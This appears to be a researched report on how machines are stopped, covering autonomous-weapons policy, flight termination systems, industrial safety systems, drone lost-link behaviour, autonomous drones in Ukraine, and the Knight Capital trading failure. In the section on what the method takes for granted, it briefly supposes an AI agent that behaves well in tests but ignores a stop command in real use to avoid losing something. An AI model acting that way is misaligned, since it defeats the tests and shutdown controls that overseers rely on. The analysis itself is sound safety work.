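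Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only a committee had passed the Senate's. The House Armed Services Committee released a final text on 8 December. Smith (2026) reported that day, in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, that the two chambers still seemed to disagree about how to pass it, because the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation. The June provisions will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the text that both chambers pass and the president signs.

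In June, the president ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in September, and the 2023 text remains the policy until a new one replaces it.

### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon wants to field autonomous weapons much faster. On 30 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The Senate committee had proposed a similar command in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

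Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the memo states that the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if no legislation passes. Funding may be a bigger obstacle, because the start-up money depends on a separate budget bill that may not pass (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*).

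The memo assigns the command to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. A single headquarters could make the weapons easier to stop, for example by setting one standard for abort commands across the services. It could also pressure reviewers to approve weapons before engineers have properly tested the abort commands.

### NATO, China, Russia and the United Nations

America's allies have adopted similar language. NATO's 2021 strategy on AI includes a principle of "governability", under which operators should be able to act when a system behaves in unintended ways. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, calls for similar safeguards. Both texts include disengaging or deactivating the system only as an example of what a state might do. The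 declaration is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

China has emphasized the off switch more in its diplomacy than the United States has. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it listed five basic features of the lethal autonomous weapons that concerned it, including that nobody could terminate the device once it had started. In a 2022 paper, it distinguished unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, which humans must be able to suspend at any time.

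Taken literally, this is stricter than the Pentagon's directive, since it would rule out any autonomous weapon without a working link. In practice, it may restrict very little, because China calls a weapon unacceptable only if it has all the listed features, including the ability to evolve by learning on its own, and hardly any real weapon would. A state could escape the ban by adding an off switch, even one that would fail under jamming.

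Russia opposes a new treaty and argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. It accepts that humans should control weapons, but wants each state to decide how. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on autonomous weapons, and Russia was one of the three states that voted against. When a General Assembly committee voted on another resolution in November 2025, the United States also opposed it.

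The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons there since 2017. In 2023, it agreed that states should, when necessary, limit these weapons' targets and the duration, area and scale of their operation, much as the Pentagon's directive does. Its latest mandate was to develop elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Decisions require consensus, so any major military power can block a binding rule.

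### How far militaries insist on an off switch

American military policy requires the ability to deactivate weapons that use AI, and US allies have endorsed weaker versions of that requirement. The design requirements are looser, because the directive permits weapons that nobody can recall and relies on limits on how long and where they can operate. This is defensible when a communications link would be easy to jam, but it means a weapon can satisfy the directive without an off switch that works throughout its flight.

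It is also hard to tell how strictly the Pentagon applies its own rules, and the strictest part, senior review, may have gone unused for the policy's first decade. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had been required to undergo senior review. This could mean that no weapon had met the criteria, or that those that did had received waivers. CSIS wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through the process. When campaigners asked about the reviews in January 2023, the Pentagon would not comment on specific weapons.

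Part of the explanation is that the policy exempts research. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, said in 2023 that it does not cover the early science and technology phase. According to Breaking Defense, even the most advanced autonomous programmes, such as the Air Force's drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, were still experimental then. More of these weapons will need reviews as they move beyond the research phase.

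The quality of the reviews will depend on the tests behind them. Under the Senate draft, the Pentagon office that oversees realistic operational testing would have to check that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. An abort command that works on a quiet test range may fail under jamming, and independent testers are the people most likely to discover this before the weapon is used in war.

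There is even less evidence from actual fighting. AI use has increased rapidly in the American war with Iran and in the war between Russia and Ukraine, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), but that is not evidence of how often operators tried to stop a weapon or whether they succeeded. In the Patriot shootdowns, which are better documented, the means of stopping the weapon existed but nobody used them in time. The Senate draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would at least let the Pentagon count cases where a stop failed or came too late.

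## How a stop command is built and tested

The strictest American rules for an off switch apply to test flights, not combat. A missile, drone or rocket that strays from a test range could hit a town. If the range's safety office judges the risk high enough, the vehicle must carry a flight termination system, separate equipment for ending the flight. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319, specifies this equipment down to the connector pins. American military test ranges and NASA share the standard, and Esrange, a Swedish space centre, follows it with minor changes, according to SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process*.

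### From the console to the charge

Range safety staff control the stop, rather than the people who want the flight to succeed. They operate the termination console, and the organisation flying the vehicle may not activate the system without their approval. A range safety officer follows the vehicle's position and the data it sends back. The console must show that its screens are still receiving new data, so that the officer does not mistake a frozen display for a normal flight.

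To end a flight, the officer sends one command to arm the system and a second to terminate the flight. The receiver must ignore a terminate command unless an arm command came before it. In the simplest version, each command is a pair of radio tones, and swapping one tone for another changes "arm" to "terminate". The signal has to get through whichever way the vehicle is pointing, so it must be at least 12 decibels (about 16 times) stronger than the receiver needs across 95% of the directions around the vehicle. A standard receiver must respond within 25 milliseconds.

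The receiver's output sets off the device that ends the flight. On the Space Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, explosive charges would have cut the motor casing open along 70% of its length, ending the thrust, according to NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems*. On a liquid-fuelled rocket, the officer can shut down the engines first. For a drone, the Range Commanders Council suggests that moving the control surfaces to make it fall may be better than using explosives.

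For a flight termination system, the safe state is a wreck in an empty area, and the standard requires termination to be irrevocable. The safe state also depends on the phase of flight. When onboard software makes the termination decision, the recommended response to a failure before launch or in orbit is to disable the termination system. For a failure between launch and orbit, it is to end the flight.

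NASA (2023) warned that companies were reusing termination units designed for uncrewed rockets on crewed ones. These units protect the public and the ground crew, but they lack the controls against accidental activation that astronauts need.

### A separate path, built twice

An officer is most likely to need the termination system when something else on the vehicle has failed. If the system drew its power from the vehicle's main battery, the electrical fault that sent a missile off course could also stop the officer from destroying it. The Range Commanders Council therefore requires the system to have its own power and work independently of the rest of the vehicle. It may share a connection with another system where termination requires one, for example to report its status or shut down an engine. Any other shared connection needs specific approval.

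Drones with an autopilot must have two ways to end the flight, one through the ordinary control link and one through an independent termination system. The ordinary controls must not be able to override the independent system, because a working autopilot might otherwise pull the drone out of the dive meant to end its flight.

No single failure must be able to prevent termination, so most vehicles carry two complete sets of equipment, each with its own battery, cables and connectors. Engineers place the sets as far apart as they can, for instance on opposite sides of a rocket, and mount them in different orientations where possible so that one shock is less likely to break both. Passive parts such as antennas need no duplicate, and small vehicles may get an exemption. Each Shuttle booster had two antennas, two receivers and two detonators, but only one safe-and-arm device, the part that keeps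 the explosives from firing until someone arms them.

The standard is less strict about false stops, allowing a single failure to cause an unwanted termination if it endangers nobody and the vehicle's owner formally accepts the risk of losing the flight. This seems right for an uncrewed test, since losing a vehicle is better than risking deaths from a failed stop.

### What 99.9% reliability means

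A flight termination system must have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. This means that a system failing more than once in 1,000 attempts would have less than a 5% chance of producing the required evidence. Federal rules for commercial launches set the same figure (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011).

Suppose engineers wanted to prove this by testing alone. A system with a reliability of exactly 0.999 has a 0.999ⁿ chance of passing n trials in a row. They would need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

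0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

Demonstrating 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the total to about 4,740. A hundred trials without a failure would already destroy many missiles, but would demonstrate a reliability of only 97% at the same confidence.

Duplicate strings make the target look much easier to reach. Suppose each string fails 3% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together in 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 of cases, or 0.09%, which is just inside the 0.1% limit. But suppose that 10% of each string's failures have a common cause, such as a bad batch of parts, that disables both strings at once. The chance of total failure is then

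(0.1 × 0.03) + (0.9 × 0.03)² = 0.003 + 0.0007 ≈ 0.37%

This is about four times worse, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. A third string would reduce the combined failure rate only to about 0.30%. Cutting each string's failure rate from 3% to 1% would bring it to 0.11%, still above the target. With strings that fail 3% of the time, the pair meets the target only if fewer than about one failure in 280 has a common cause. This is why the standard emphasizes separate batteries and physical distance so heavily.

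Since nobody can run thousands of full trials, designers combine tests of components with analysis. They add up the predicted failure rates of the parts and look for any single fault that could disable both strings. They also test samples under harsher conditions than they expect in flight. For example, they shake a component at twice the level of the routine acceptance test for three times as long. The battery must last at least 50% longer than the mission requires.

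The 0.999 figure is mostly a prediction, because the standard's recommended method treats a system as meeting the target if it complies with the design and testing rules. The parts analysis uses failure rates from a 1991 Pentagon handbook, which may be inaccurate for newer electronics. A design that passes is probably very reliable, but nobody has confirmed by observation that it fails less than once in 1,000 times.

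The figure also covers only the equipment on the vehicle. The Code of Federal Regulations sets a separate 0.999 requirement for the ground command system, which includes the switches, software, transmitters and any air conditioning the equipment depends on. If both systems only just met their requirements, a command would fail about once in 500 attempts, not counting mistakes by the officer.

Newer federal rules allow some launches to use a "reduced reliability" system. Under draft guidance in the Federal Register (2025), the system's design should still ensure that no credible fault increases the risk to the public.

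### Checks before launch

A system may be damaged after it passes its factory tests, so the Range Commanders Council requires more checks as the launch approaches. Ranges can adjust the usual limits below.

| Latest check must be within | What engineers test |
|---|---|
| 180 days of flight | Receivers and other electronics |
| 90 days | Antennas and radio equipment, installed on the vehicle |
| 10 days | Many types of explosive initiator |
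| 3 days | The whole system on its flight batteries, with simulators in place of the initiators |
| 1 hour | A radio command from the range's own transmitter, with the initiators made safe |

The three-day check comes closest to a real stop. It shows that a command produces enough energy to fire the initiators, but not that the explosives will work. Engineers must repeat the check if anyone unplugs a connector afterwards or lightning strikes. They must also investigate any result that differs from those of similar units, even one within the permitted limits, because it may be an early sign of a defect.

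If any part of the termination system behaves unexpectedly in flight, even if the vehicle itself flies perfectly, later flights automatically lose their approval until the range accepts a written explanation.

### The wrong aircraft obeys

On 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, crashed about 20 minutes into a test flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California. *Global Hawk UAV crashes at Edwards* (Baker, 1999) reported that nobody was hurt and no property on the ground was damaged. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* reported that the drone had shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral dive. Its termination system had worked as designed, in response to a command meant for something else.

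The signal came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where another team was testing a termination transmitter. The programme manager told the aviation reporter Guy Norris that the drone had been flying high enough to pick it up from more than 250 kilometres away. Aviation Week's *Global Hawk crash* gives the drone's altitude as 41,000 feet. At that height, a drone can receive radio signals from roughly 450 kilometres away. Air Force rules required teams to coordinate frequencies only within a single training area, and FlightGlobal reported that Edwards and Nellis were in different ones. The rules therefore did not cover every team whose commands could reach the drone.

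An enemy could deliberately send a stop command to every aircraft that accepts commands from anyone. Requiring an arm command first doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can send that too. A NASA briefing describes two older kinds of termination system. One uses three tones in a simple sequence, and the other uses a longer code based on an eleven-character alphabet, which the briefing calls "secure but not encrypted". A longer code is harder to guess, but if it stays the same, an attacker can record it and replay it.

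The usual protection against forged or replayed stop commands is authentication. The transmitter and receiver share a secret key. The transmitter uses the key to calculate a short code from the command and a number that changes each time, then sends the command, the number and the code. The receiver repeats the calculation and carries out the command only if the codes match and it has not received that number before. An attacker without the key cannot calculate a valid code, and the receiver rejects a recording of an old command because its number has already been used. Researchers have tried a related approach, signed stop requests, with AI agents.

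According to NASA, the Global Hawk crash was one of the events that led to an enhanced termination system, which sends commands as digital messages. But the 2025 standard still allows receivers that use simple tones, and it publishes the tone sequence. It requires receivers to reject interfering signals less than 80% as strong as the range's own, but an attacker might send a stronger signal. Ranges can accept this risk more easily than armies can, because test flights are mostly short and happen in areas the range controls.

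Authentication can also make a stop fail, because a receiver loaded with the wrong key will reject a genuine command. The radio check in the last hour before launch should catch this, but a weapon that spends months in the field may not get such a check. The standard's guidance on software says that safety must take precedence if a security measure would endanger the public. Commanders in a war might reasonably put security first, since a forged stop could disable their weapons during a battle.

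### Replacing the officer with rules

As with the tractor, most of the delay in stopping a rocket comes from the person. A rocket travelling at 2 kilometres per second covers 50 metres in the 25 milliseconds that a receiver may take to respond. If the officer needs five seconds to notice a problem and decide what to do, the rocket covers 10 kilometres in that time.

An autonomous flight safety system removes this delay by making the decision on board. Before launch, engineers load it with rules for the mission, such as a boundary the rocket must not cross. During flight, it checks data from at least two independent tracking sources against those rules. If the rocket violates a rule, flies erratically or starts to break up, the system ends the flight.

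People still make the judgments, but before the launch. Two independent organisations check the rules. Engineers then simulate normal flights and failures to confirm that the system ends the flight when it should and at no other time. The standard also recommends a separate circuit that ends the flight if the computers stop working properly. This protects the public but causes more false stops.

SpaceX's Falcon 9 made the first flight with such a system from the Eastern Range in Florida on 19 February 2017, according to Patrick Space Force Base's *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space* (2017). The change saves time, money and staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* reports that each launch now needs about a dozen fewer of the base's facilities.

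In 2019, General John Raymond ordered launch companies using the main ranges in Florida and California to switch from radio commands by 1 October 2025, according to Defense Daily. It reports that the ranges will support them for existing test programmes only until 1 October 2030, and that programmes that need them after that must provide their own equipment.

On these launches, the officer no longer has a switch. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *New automated system ensures launch safety* quotes the base's safety chief as saying that ground transmitters cannot terminate such a flight. An attacker therefore has no radio command to forge, but could try to falsify the rocket's position data. Requiring two tracking sources makes this harder, especially if one measures the rocket's own motion and needs no outside signal.

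Giving up the switch is reasonable for a rocket because the decision to stop it is simple. Engineers can describe in advance the places where it could kill people, and the rocket should not continue if it is heading for one of them. The decision is harder for an autonomous weapon, which can hit the wrong target without leaving its permitted area.

### Emergency stops in industry

The international standard for electrical equipment on machinery, including factory machines, is IEC 60204-1, which defines three ways of stopping. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop uses the power to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

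The right stop category depends on the machine's safe state. Cutting the power immediately (category 0) stops a small conveyor belt quickly, but a heavy spinning roller might coast for minutes, so it is safer to brake it before cutting the power (category 1). Emergency stops must be category 0 or 1. Category 2 leaves the power on, which is suitable for routine pauses, but the machine could start moving again while someone is reaching into it.

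A worker has to notice the danger before pressing a button, so chemical plants and refineries also use safety instrumented systems, which halt a process automatically. A sensor detects a dangerous condition such as high pressure, a controller determines whether a stop is needed, and a valve or switch stops the process. Engineers usually keep this equipment separate from the plant's ordinary controls, for the same reason that a missile's termination system has its own battery.

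The standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 grade safety systems by safety integrity level, or SIL. If a plant needs a safety function no more than once a year, its SIL limits the average chance that it will fail when needed. If the function is in frequent or constant use, the SIL limits the rate of dangerous failures.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures, if in frequent or constant use |
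|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

A flight termination system that only just met its target would be on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

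To choose a safety integrity level (SIL), engineers compare how often the danger arises with how often they can tolerate an accident. Suppose a tank would overflow once in 10 years without protection, and the company will accept one overflow in 5,000 years. The automatic shut-off may then fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 2.

Whether the shut-off achieves this depends partly on how often someone tests it. If its valve develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average and is tested every year, a fault goes unnoticed for about six months, so the valve is out of order 1% of the time. That is five times the allowed rate, even before counting faults in the sensor and controller. The company would have to test the valve about every ten weeks, or fit a second one and make sure the same dirt or corrosion does not jam both.

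### What the method takes for granted

All these calculations assume that the machine in use is the one that engineers tested, and the Range Commanders Council enforces this strictly. Engineers adapt the standard to each vehicle, and a design can lose its approval if it changes substantially. They must repeat the whole-system check whenever they load new software, except for approved last-minute updates such as wind data. Applying the same rule to an AI agent would be expensive, because its developer may replace the underlying model every few months and its users may connect it to new tools every day.

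The method also assumes that engineers know how the machine can fail. The standard calls for analysts to identify every possible failure, including a single wrong bit in a computer's memory, and estimate the probability of each. But even a complete analysis of the Global Hawk's parts could have missed the cause of its crash, because every part worked. The fault was in a rule about which teams had to coordinate their frequencies. This kind of problem is even harder to find in a system that can do many different things, since nobody can list all the situations it might face.

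Finally, engineers assume that the machine does not react to the equipment that stops it. That is true of a missile or a valve, so a test can predict what will happen in an emergency. An AI agent that could tell tests from real use might stop in all 2,995 trials and then ignore a stop command in real use if stopping meant losing something.

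## Stopping a machine that cannot be reached

A stop command is useless if a hill or a jammer blocks it. Engineers deal with this by designing the machine to stop unless something keeps it running.

### Halting by default

The simplest example is the dead man's switch. A train driver has to hold down a pedal, and if the driver collapses, the pedal springs up and the brakes come on. The bar on a lawnmower's handle works the same way. These switches fail if something other than the operator's effort holds them down. In 2003, a train driver near Sydney had a heart attack, the weight of his legs kept the pedal down, and the train derailed on a bend, killing seven people. Many trains therefore also require the driver to respond to regular prompts.

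Expiring permits can stop a machine at a distance. The supervisor's computer sends the tractor a permit that lasts, say, ten minutes, and the tractor halts when its latest permit runs out. Nitzberg's idea that chips should need a fresh message every minute works the same way. Under such a scheme, an attacker can halt the machine by blocking the messages, or forge them to keep it running after its owner wants it to stop. Permits therefore need the same authentication as stop commands.

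Limits on area, such as the tractor's virtual fence, and limits on fuel both work without sending the machine any messages. A fuel limit is cruder but harder to defeat. A drone with a 40-minute battery will come down within 40 minutes whatever its software does, though it may land somewhere its owner doesn't want it to.

### One cycle of a watchdog timer

A watchdog timer applies the same principle to the machine's own computer. It is a small counting circuit, separate from the processor, that steps in when the program stops responding. On the tractor, it might work like this:

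1. The counter starts at 500 milliseconds and counts down on its own clock.
2. The tractor's program reads the sensors, calculates the steering and sends commands to the wheels, which takes about 100 milliseconds.
3. The program checks that every part of that work finished and gave a plausible result. If so, it sends a pulse that puts the counter back to 500, and the cycle begins again.
4. One day the program freezes while waiting for a broken sensor, so it sends no pulse.
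5. The counter reaches zero and cuts the power to the drive. That power was also holding off a spring-loaded brake, which now closes.
6. The circuit restarts the computer, but the tractor stays where it is until someone has checked it.

At 3 metres per second, the tractor travels at most 1.5 metres between the last pulse and the start of braking.

The check in step 3 matters because a frozen program can keep sending pulses, for instance if it is stuck repeating the line that sends them. Some watchdogs also treat a pulse that arrives too early as a fault. But no watchdog of this kind will detect a program that runs normally with the wrong map.

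### The price in false stops

The same timer can monitor the radio link. Suppose the farm office sends the tractor one message a second, and one message in a hundred goes missing at random. The farmer has to decide how many missed messages in a row should halt the tractor.

| Missed messages before a halt | Average time between false stops | Distance travelled before braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 2 minutes | 3 metres |
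| 2 | about 3 hours | 6 metres |
| 3 | about 12 days | 9 metres |
| 5 | about 320 years | 15 metres |

Real interruptions come in bursts, so five is a less obvious choice than it looks. If the tractor spends ten seconds behind a barn on every lap of the field, it will halt each time at any of these settings.

In all such designs, halting by default makes failed stops rarer but false stops more common. A tractor that waits for a stop command cannot be stopped behind a barn that blocks the signal, whereas one with a timer that runs out when the signal is lost will stop there even if nothing is wrong. A false stop means some lost ploughing for a farmer but is much more serious for an army, because an enemy with a jammer can cause false stops at will.

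### Mines and torpedoes that disarm themselves

Governments wrote this principle into the law of war long before there were computers. A naval mine that drifts loose can sink any ship that touches it, including a neutral one after the war is over, and nobody can send it a command. Hague Convention VIII of 1907, in the text published by the US State Department, therefore banned three things:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them
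- anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose
- torpedoes that do not become harmless when they have missed

The first rule is a timer. The rule on anchored mines is closer to an area limit, with the mooring cable as the boundary.

The convention had large gaps. States that did not yet own mines of this design only had to convert their stock "as soon as possible". The rules applied only if every state in the war was a party, so if an outsider joined, the others were no longer bound. The convention also leaves out modern influence mines, which a ship can set off without touching them. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, says the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, but concludes that it has influenced customary law on sea mines.

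*Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the treaty under which the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are held, sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines scattered on land by artillery or aircraft. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines and 1,000 fail to destroy themselves, the backup must disable at least 990 of those within the 120 days.

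The backup, self-deactivation, halts the mine by default. The protocol defines it as the irreversible exhaustion of a part the mine needs, such as a battery. Unlike a self-destruct charge, which has to fire at the right moment, a battery runs down without any mechanism having to work. The protocol also forbids fitting such a mine with an anti-handling device, which explodes when someone tampers with the mine, if the device could still work after the mine has stopped working.

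The protocol allows the same failure rate, one in 1,000, that American test ranges allow for flight termination equipment, but it sets no confidence level or test method. It also does not require hand-laid anti-personnel mines to expire if they are inside a marked, fenced and monitored area, and scattered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruct or neutralising mechanism only "to the extent feasible". States could put off the time limits for older anti-personnel mines for up to nine years after the protocol took effect in December 1998. The United Nations' status page for the treaty, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, lists 107 parties. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines altogether under a separate 1997 treaty.

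### What drones do when they lose the link

A mine can simply deactivate, but a drone that loses its link in flight still has to do something. Before take-off, its designers or crew choose what that will be.

| Response | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position or circle | The link will probably return soon | The battery or fuel runs out |
| Return to a set point | The route home is clear | The stored position is wrong, or something is in the way |
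| Land at once | A small drone is over open ground | There is water, traffic or an enemy below |
| Continue the mission | The route is fixed and harmless, or the drone is attacking under jamming | Nobody can correct or cancel it |
| Terminate the flight | The drone is over an empty test range | The wreck hits someone |

Many drones combine these, for example by circling for a few minutes and then flying home. Crews of large military drones usually load a lost-link route in advance and update it during the flight, because a route that was safe an hour earlier may now cross the paths of other aircraft.

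A bad choice can make a brief loss of signal more serious. On 27 September 2016, a 25-kilogram helicopter drone was making a test flight from a beach at Ballina in New South Wales, about 4 kilometres from an airport. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55* (2017) describes how the pilot prepared for the flight by loading a map image and entering the coordinates of two of its corners. One latitude was entered as north, the software's default, instead of south. As a result, every point the pilot then placed on the map was wrong, including "home", which was placed in the Coral Sea about 1,200 kilometres away.

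None of this mattered while the pilot flew by hand. After about seven minutes the link dropped, and the drone set off for its false home. It was designed not to respond to the joystick in that mode, and searchers never found it. The pilot reported trying a "hold" command, but the ground station had no record of one. The drone could fly for an hour at most, which was not long enough to get anywhere near the Coral Sea, so it stopped when its battery ran out.

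The timer worked. It was supposed to act after two seconds without a link in manual flight, although the ATSB's account of the flight also gives the delay as 30 seconds. The fault was in a stored position that nobody had used until the emergency. The pilot and an observer said they had checked every waypoint, but the operator's checklist did not include the screen showing the planned flight's total distance, which would have made the error obvious. Hovering or landing on the beach would have been safer here, but hovering or landing might not have been safer over the sea or a crowd.

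### When cutting the power is dangerous

The right default depends on the machine's safe state. A circular saw is safe once the power is off and the blade has stopped, so its designers can make every fault cut the power, but an aircraft needs working controls until it is on the ground.

When a nuclear reactor loses power, its chain reaction should stop but its cooling must continue. In many designs, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a power cut drops them in and ends the chain reaction. But radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of full power, or 180 megawatts in a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat. Most plants need pumps to carry this heat away. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

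### Machines that act on silence

Air pressure holds the brakes off along a whole train, so if a hose breaks, the pressure falls and the brakes stop the train. A designer can instead make the loss of a signal start an action. Former Soviet officers have described a Cold War system called Perimeter, which leaders could switch on in a crisis. If it then lost contact with them and its sensors detected nuclear explosions, a small crew in a bunker would receive the authority to launch the country's missiles. The purpose was deterrence, since killing the leadership would no longer prevent retaliation.

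Both devices detect when a signal stops. A broken link halts the train, but it would have moved Perimeter one step closer to nuclear war, so the system also required other conditions and a human crew. An attack drone is a much smaller weapon, but if it carries on after losing contact with its operator, the broken link does not make it safe either.

### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced many such drones. The standard small attack drone is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers over a radio link while watching video from its camera. Radio noise can cut that link, so a jammer in effect gives the defender an off switch for the attacker's drones.

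One answer is to replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable. Some drones trail one back to the operator, which makes them immune to radio jamming, as Wiggins (2026) explains. The operator stays in control and can still turn the drone away on seeing a civilian through the camera. But the drone can fly no further than its cable, and the cable can snag or break.

The other answer to jamming is to make drones depend less on the link to their operator. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported that pilots still fly the drones by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch to the target. By August, Ukraine was increasingly using drones that can finish an attack after jamming has cut off the operator, according to *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (24 Канал, 2026). RSIS (2026) describes longer-range one-way attack drones, such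 as the American-developed Hornet, which fly 30 to 200 kilometres and use AI to home in on targets semi-autonomously. Analysts counted 130 strikes by drones of this class on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026.

Most of these weapons still depend on a person to choose the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that they typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. The person's last chance to reconsider depends on how far the weapon flies without a link. If a drone flying at 25 metres per second locks on from 500 metres and then loses its link, it is out of reach for 20 seconds, much like a Javelin missile. If it flies 100 kilometres at that speed without a link, it is out of reach for more than an hour.

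Some drones now have no communication link to an operator. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators believe that an operator programmed a destination, such as a petrol station, and that the drone then picked its final target there, such as a propane tank. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

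The account comes largely from Ukrainian experts and officials, whose country is a party to the war, although reporters photographed the computers in two of the drones. If the account is right, nobody could have recalled the drone by radio, because it lacked even the receive-only antenna that Heins suggested. An off switch might not have saved anyone, since someone in the Russian unit would have had to want to use it, and a petrol station may have been the unit's intended target.

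In *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник*, Сизов (2026) reports that the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi described a Ukrainian test held near Bakhmut about two years ago. The drones lost contact with their operator on entering a set area, then searched for targets and attacked without further orders. The developers later found wrecked equipment and dead Russian soldiers there. Without a link, they could not watch the attacks as they happened, so they could neither notice a mistake nor stop it. The method is not widely used. Meduza reports that Ukraine is also testing AI that selects targets in Russian-occupied Crimea.

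In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) writes that a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years. Jamming strengthens the incentive to deploy such drones, and she worries that this incentive will push aside human decisions about proportionality and civilians.

An army that gives up its communication link to a weapon can still set limits before launch. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia has fitted these drones with navigation that uses stored images of the terrain, so that they depend less on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam. The same navigation could also keep a drone within a preset boundary even when it receives false satellite signals.

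## Stopping automated trading

The owner of a trading program can unplug the servers it runs on, whereas nobody can recall an attack drone that has no radio. Nobody approves the program's orders individually, because it can send thousands in the time a person takes to read one. People sometimes say that armies insist on an off switch for their weapons while financial firms let programs trade billions of dollars unsupervised, but this is only partly true, because firms, exchanges and regulators have several ways of stopping such programs. They added many of these after two failures. In 2010 prices collapsed even though no single program had broken down, and in 2012 a firm took 45 minutes to stop its own software.

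### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order-routing program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US stock market regulator, the SEC, describes how SMARS went wrong. Knight accepted the settlement without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

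SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had its own stop, a counter that added up the shares traded and ended the flow of small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. Turning on the setting would therefore start the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

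The first warnings came on 1 August at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. An internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began at 9:30, the eighth server started sending small orders and, without the counter to stop it, kept sending them. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but could not pass this on to SMARS. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second.

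When the market opened, senior staff saw that a large position was building up in one of the firm's accounts. But the account collected unmatched trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and did not show the account's limit. It also lagged when trading was heavy, so some of its figures were wrong.

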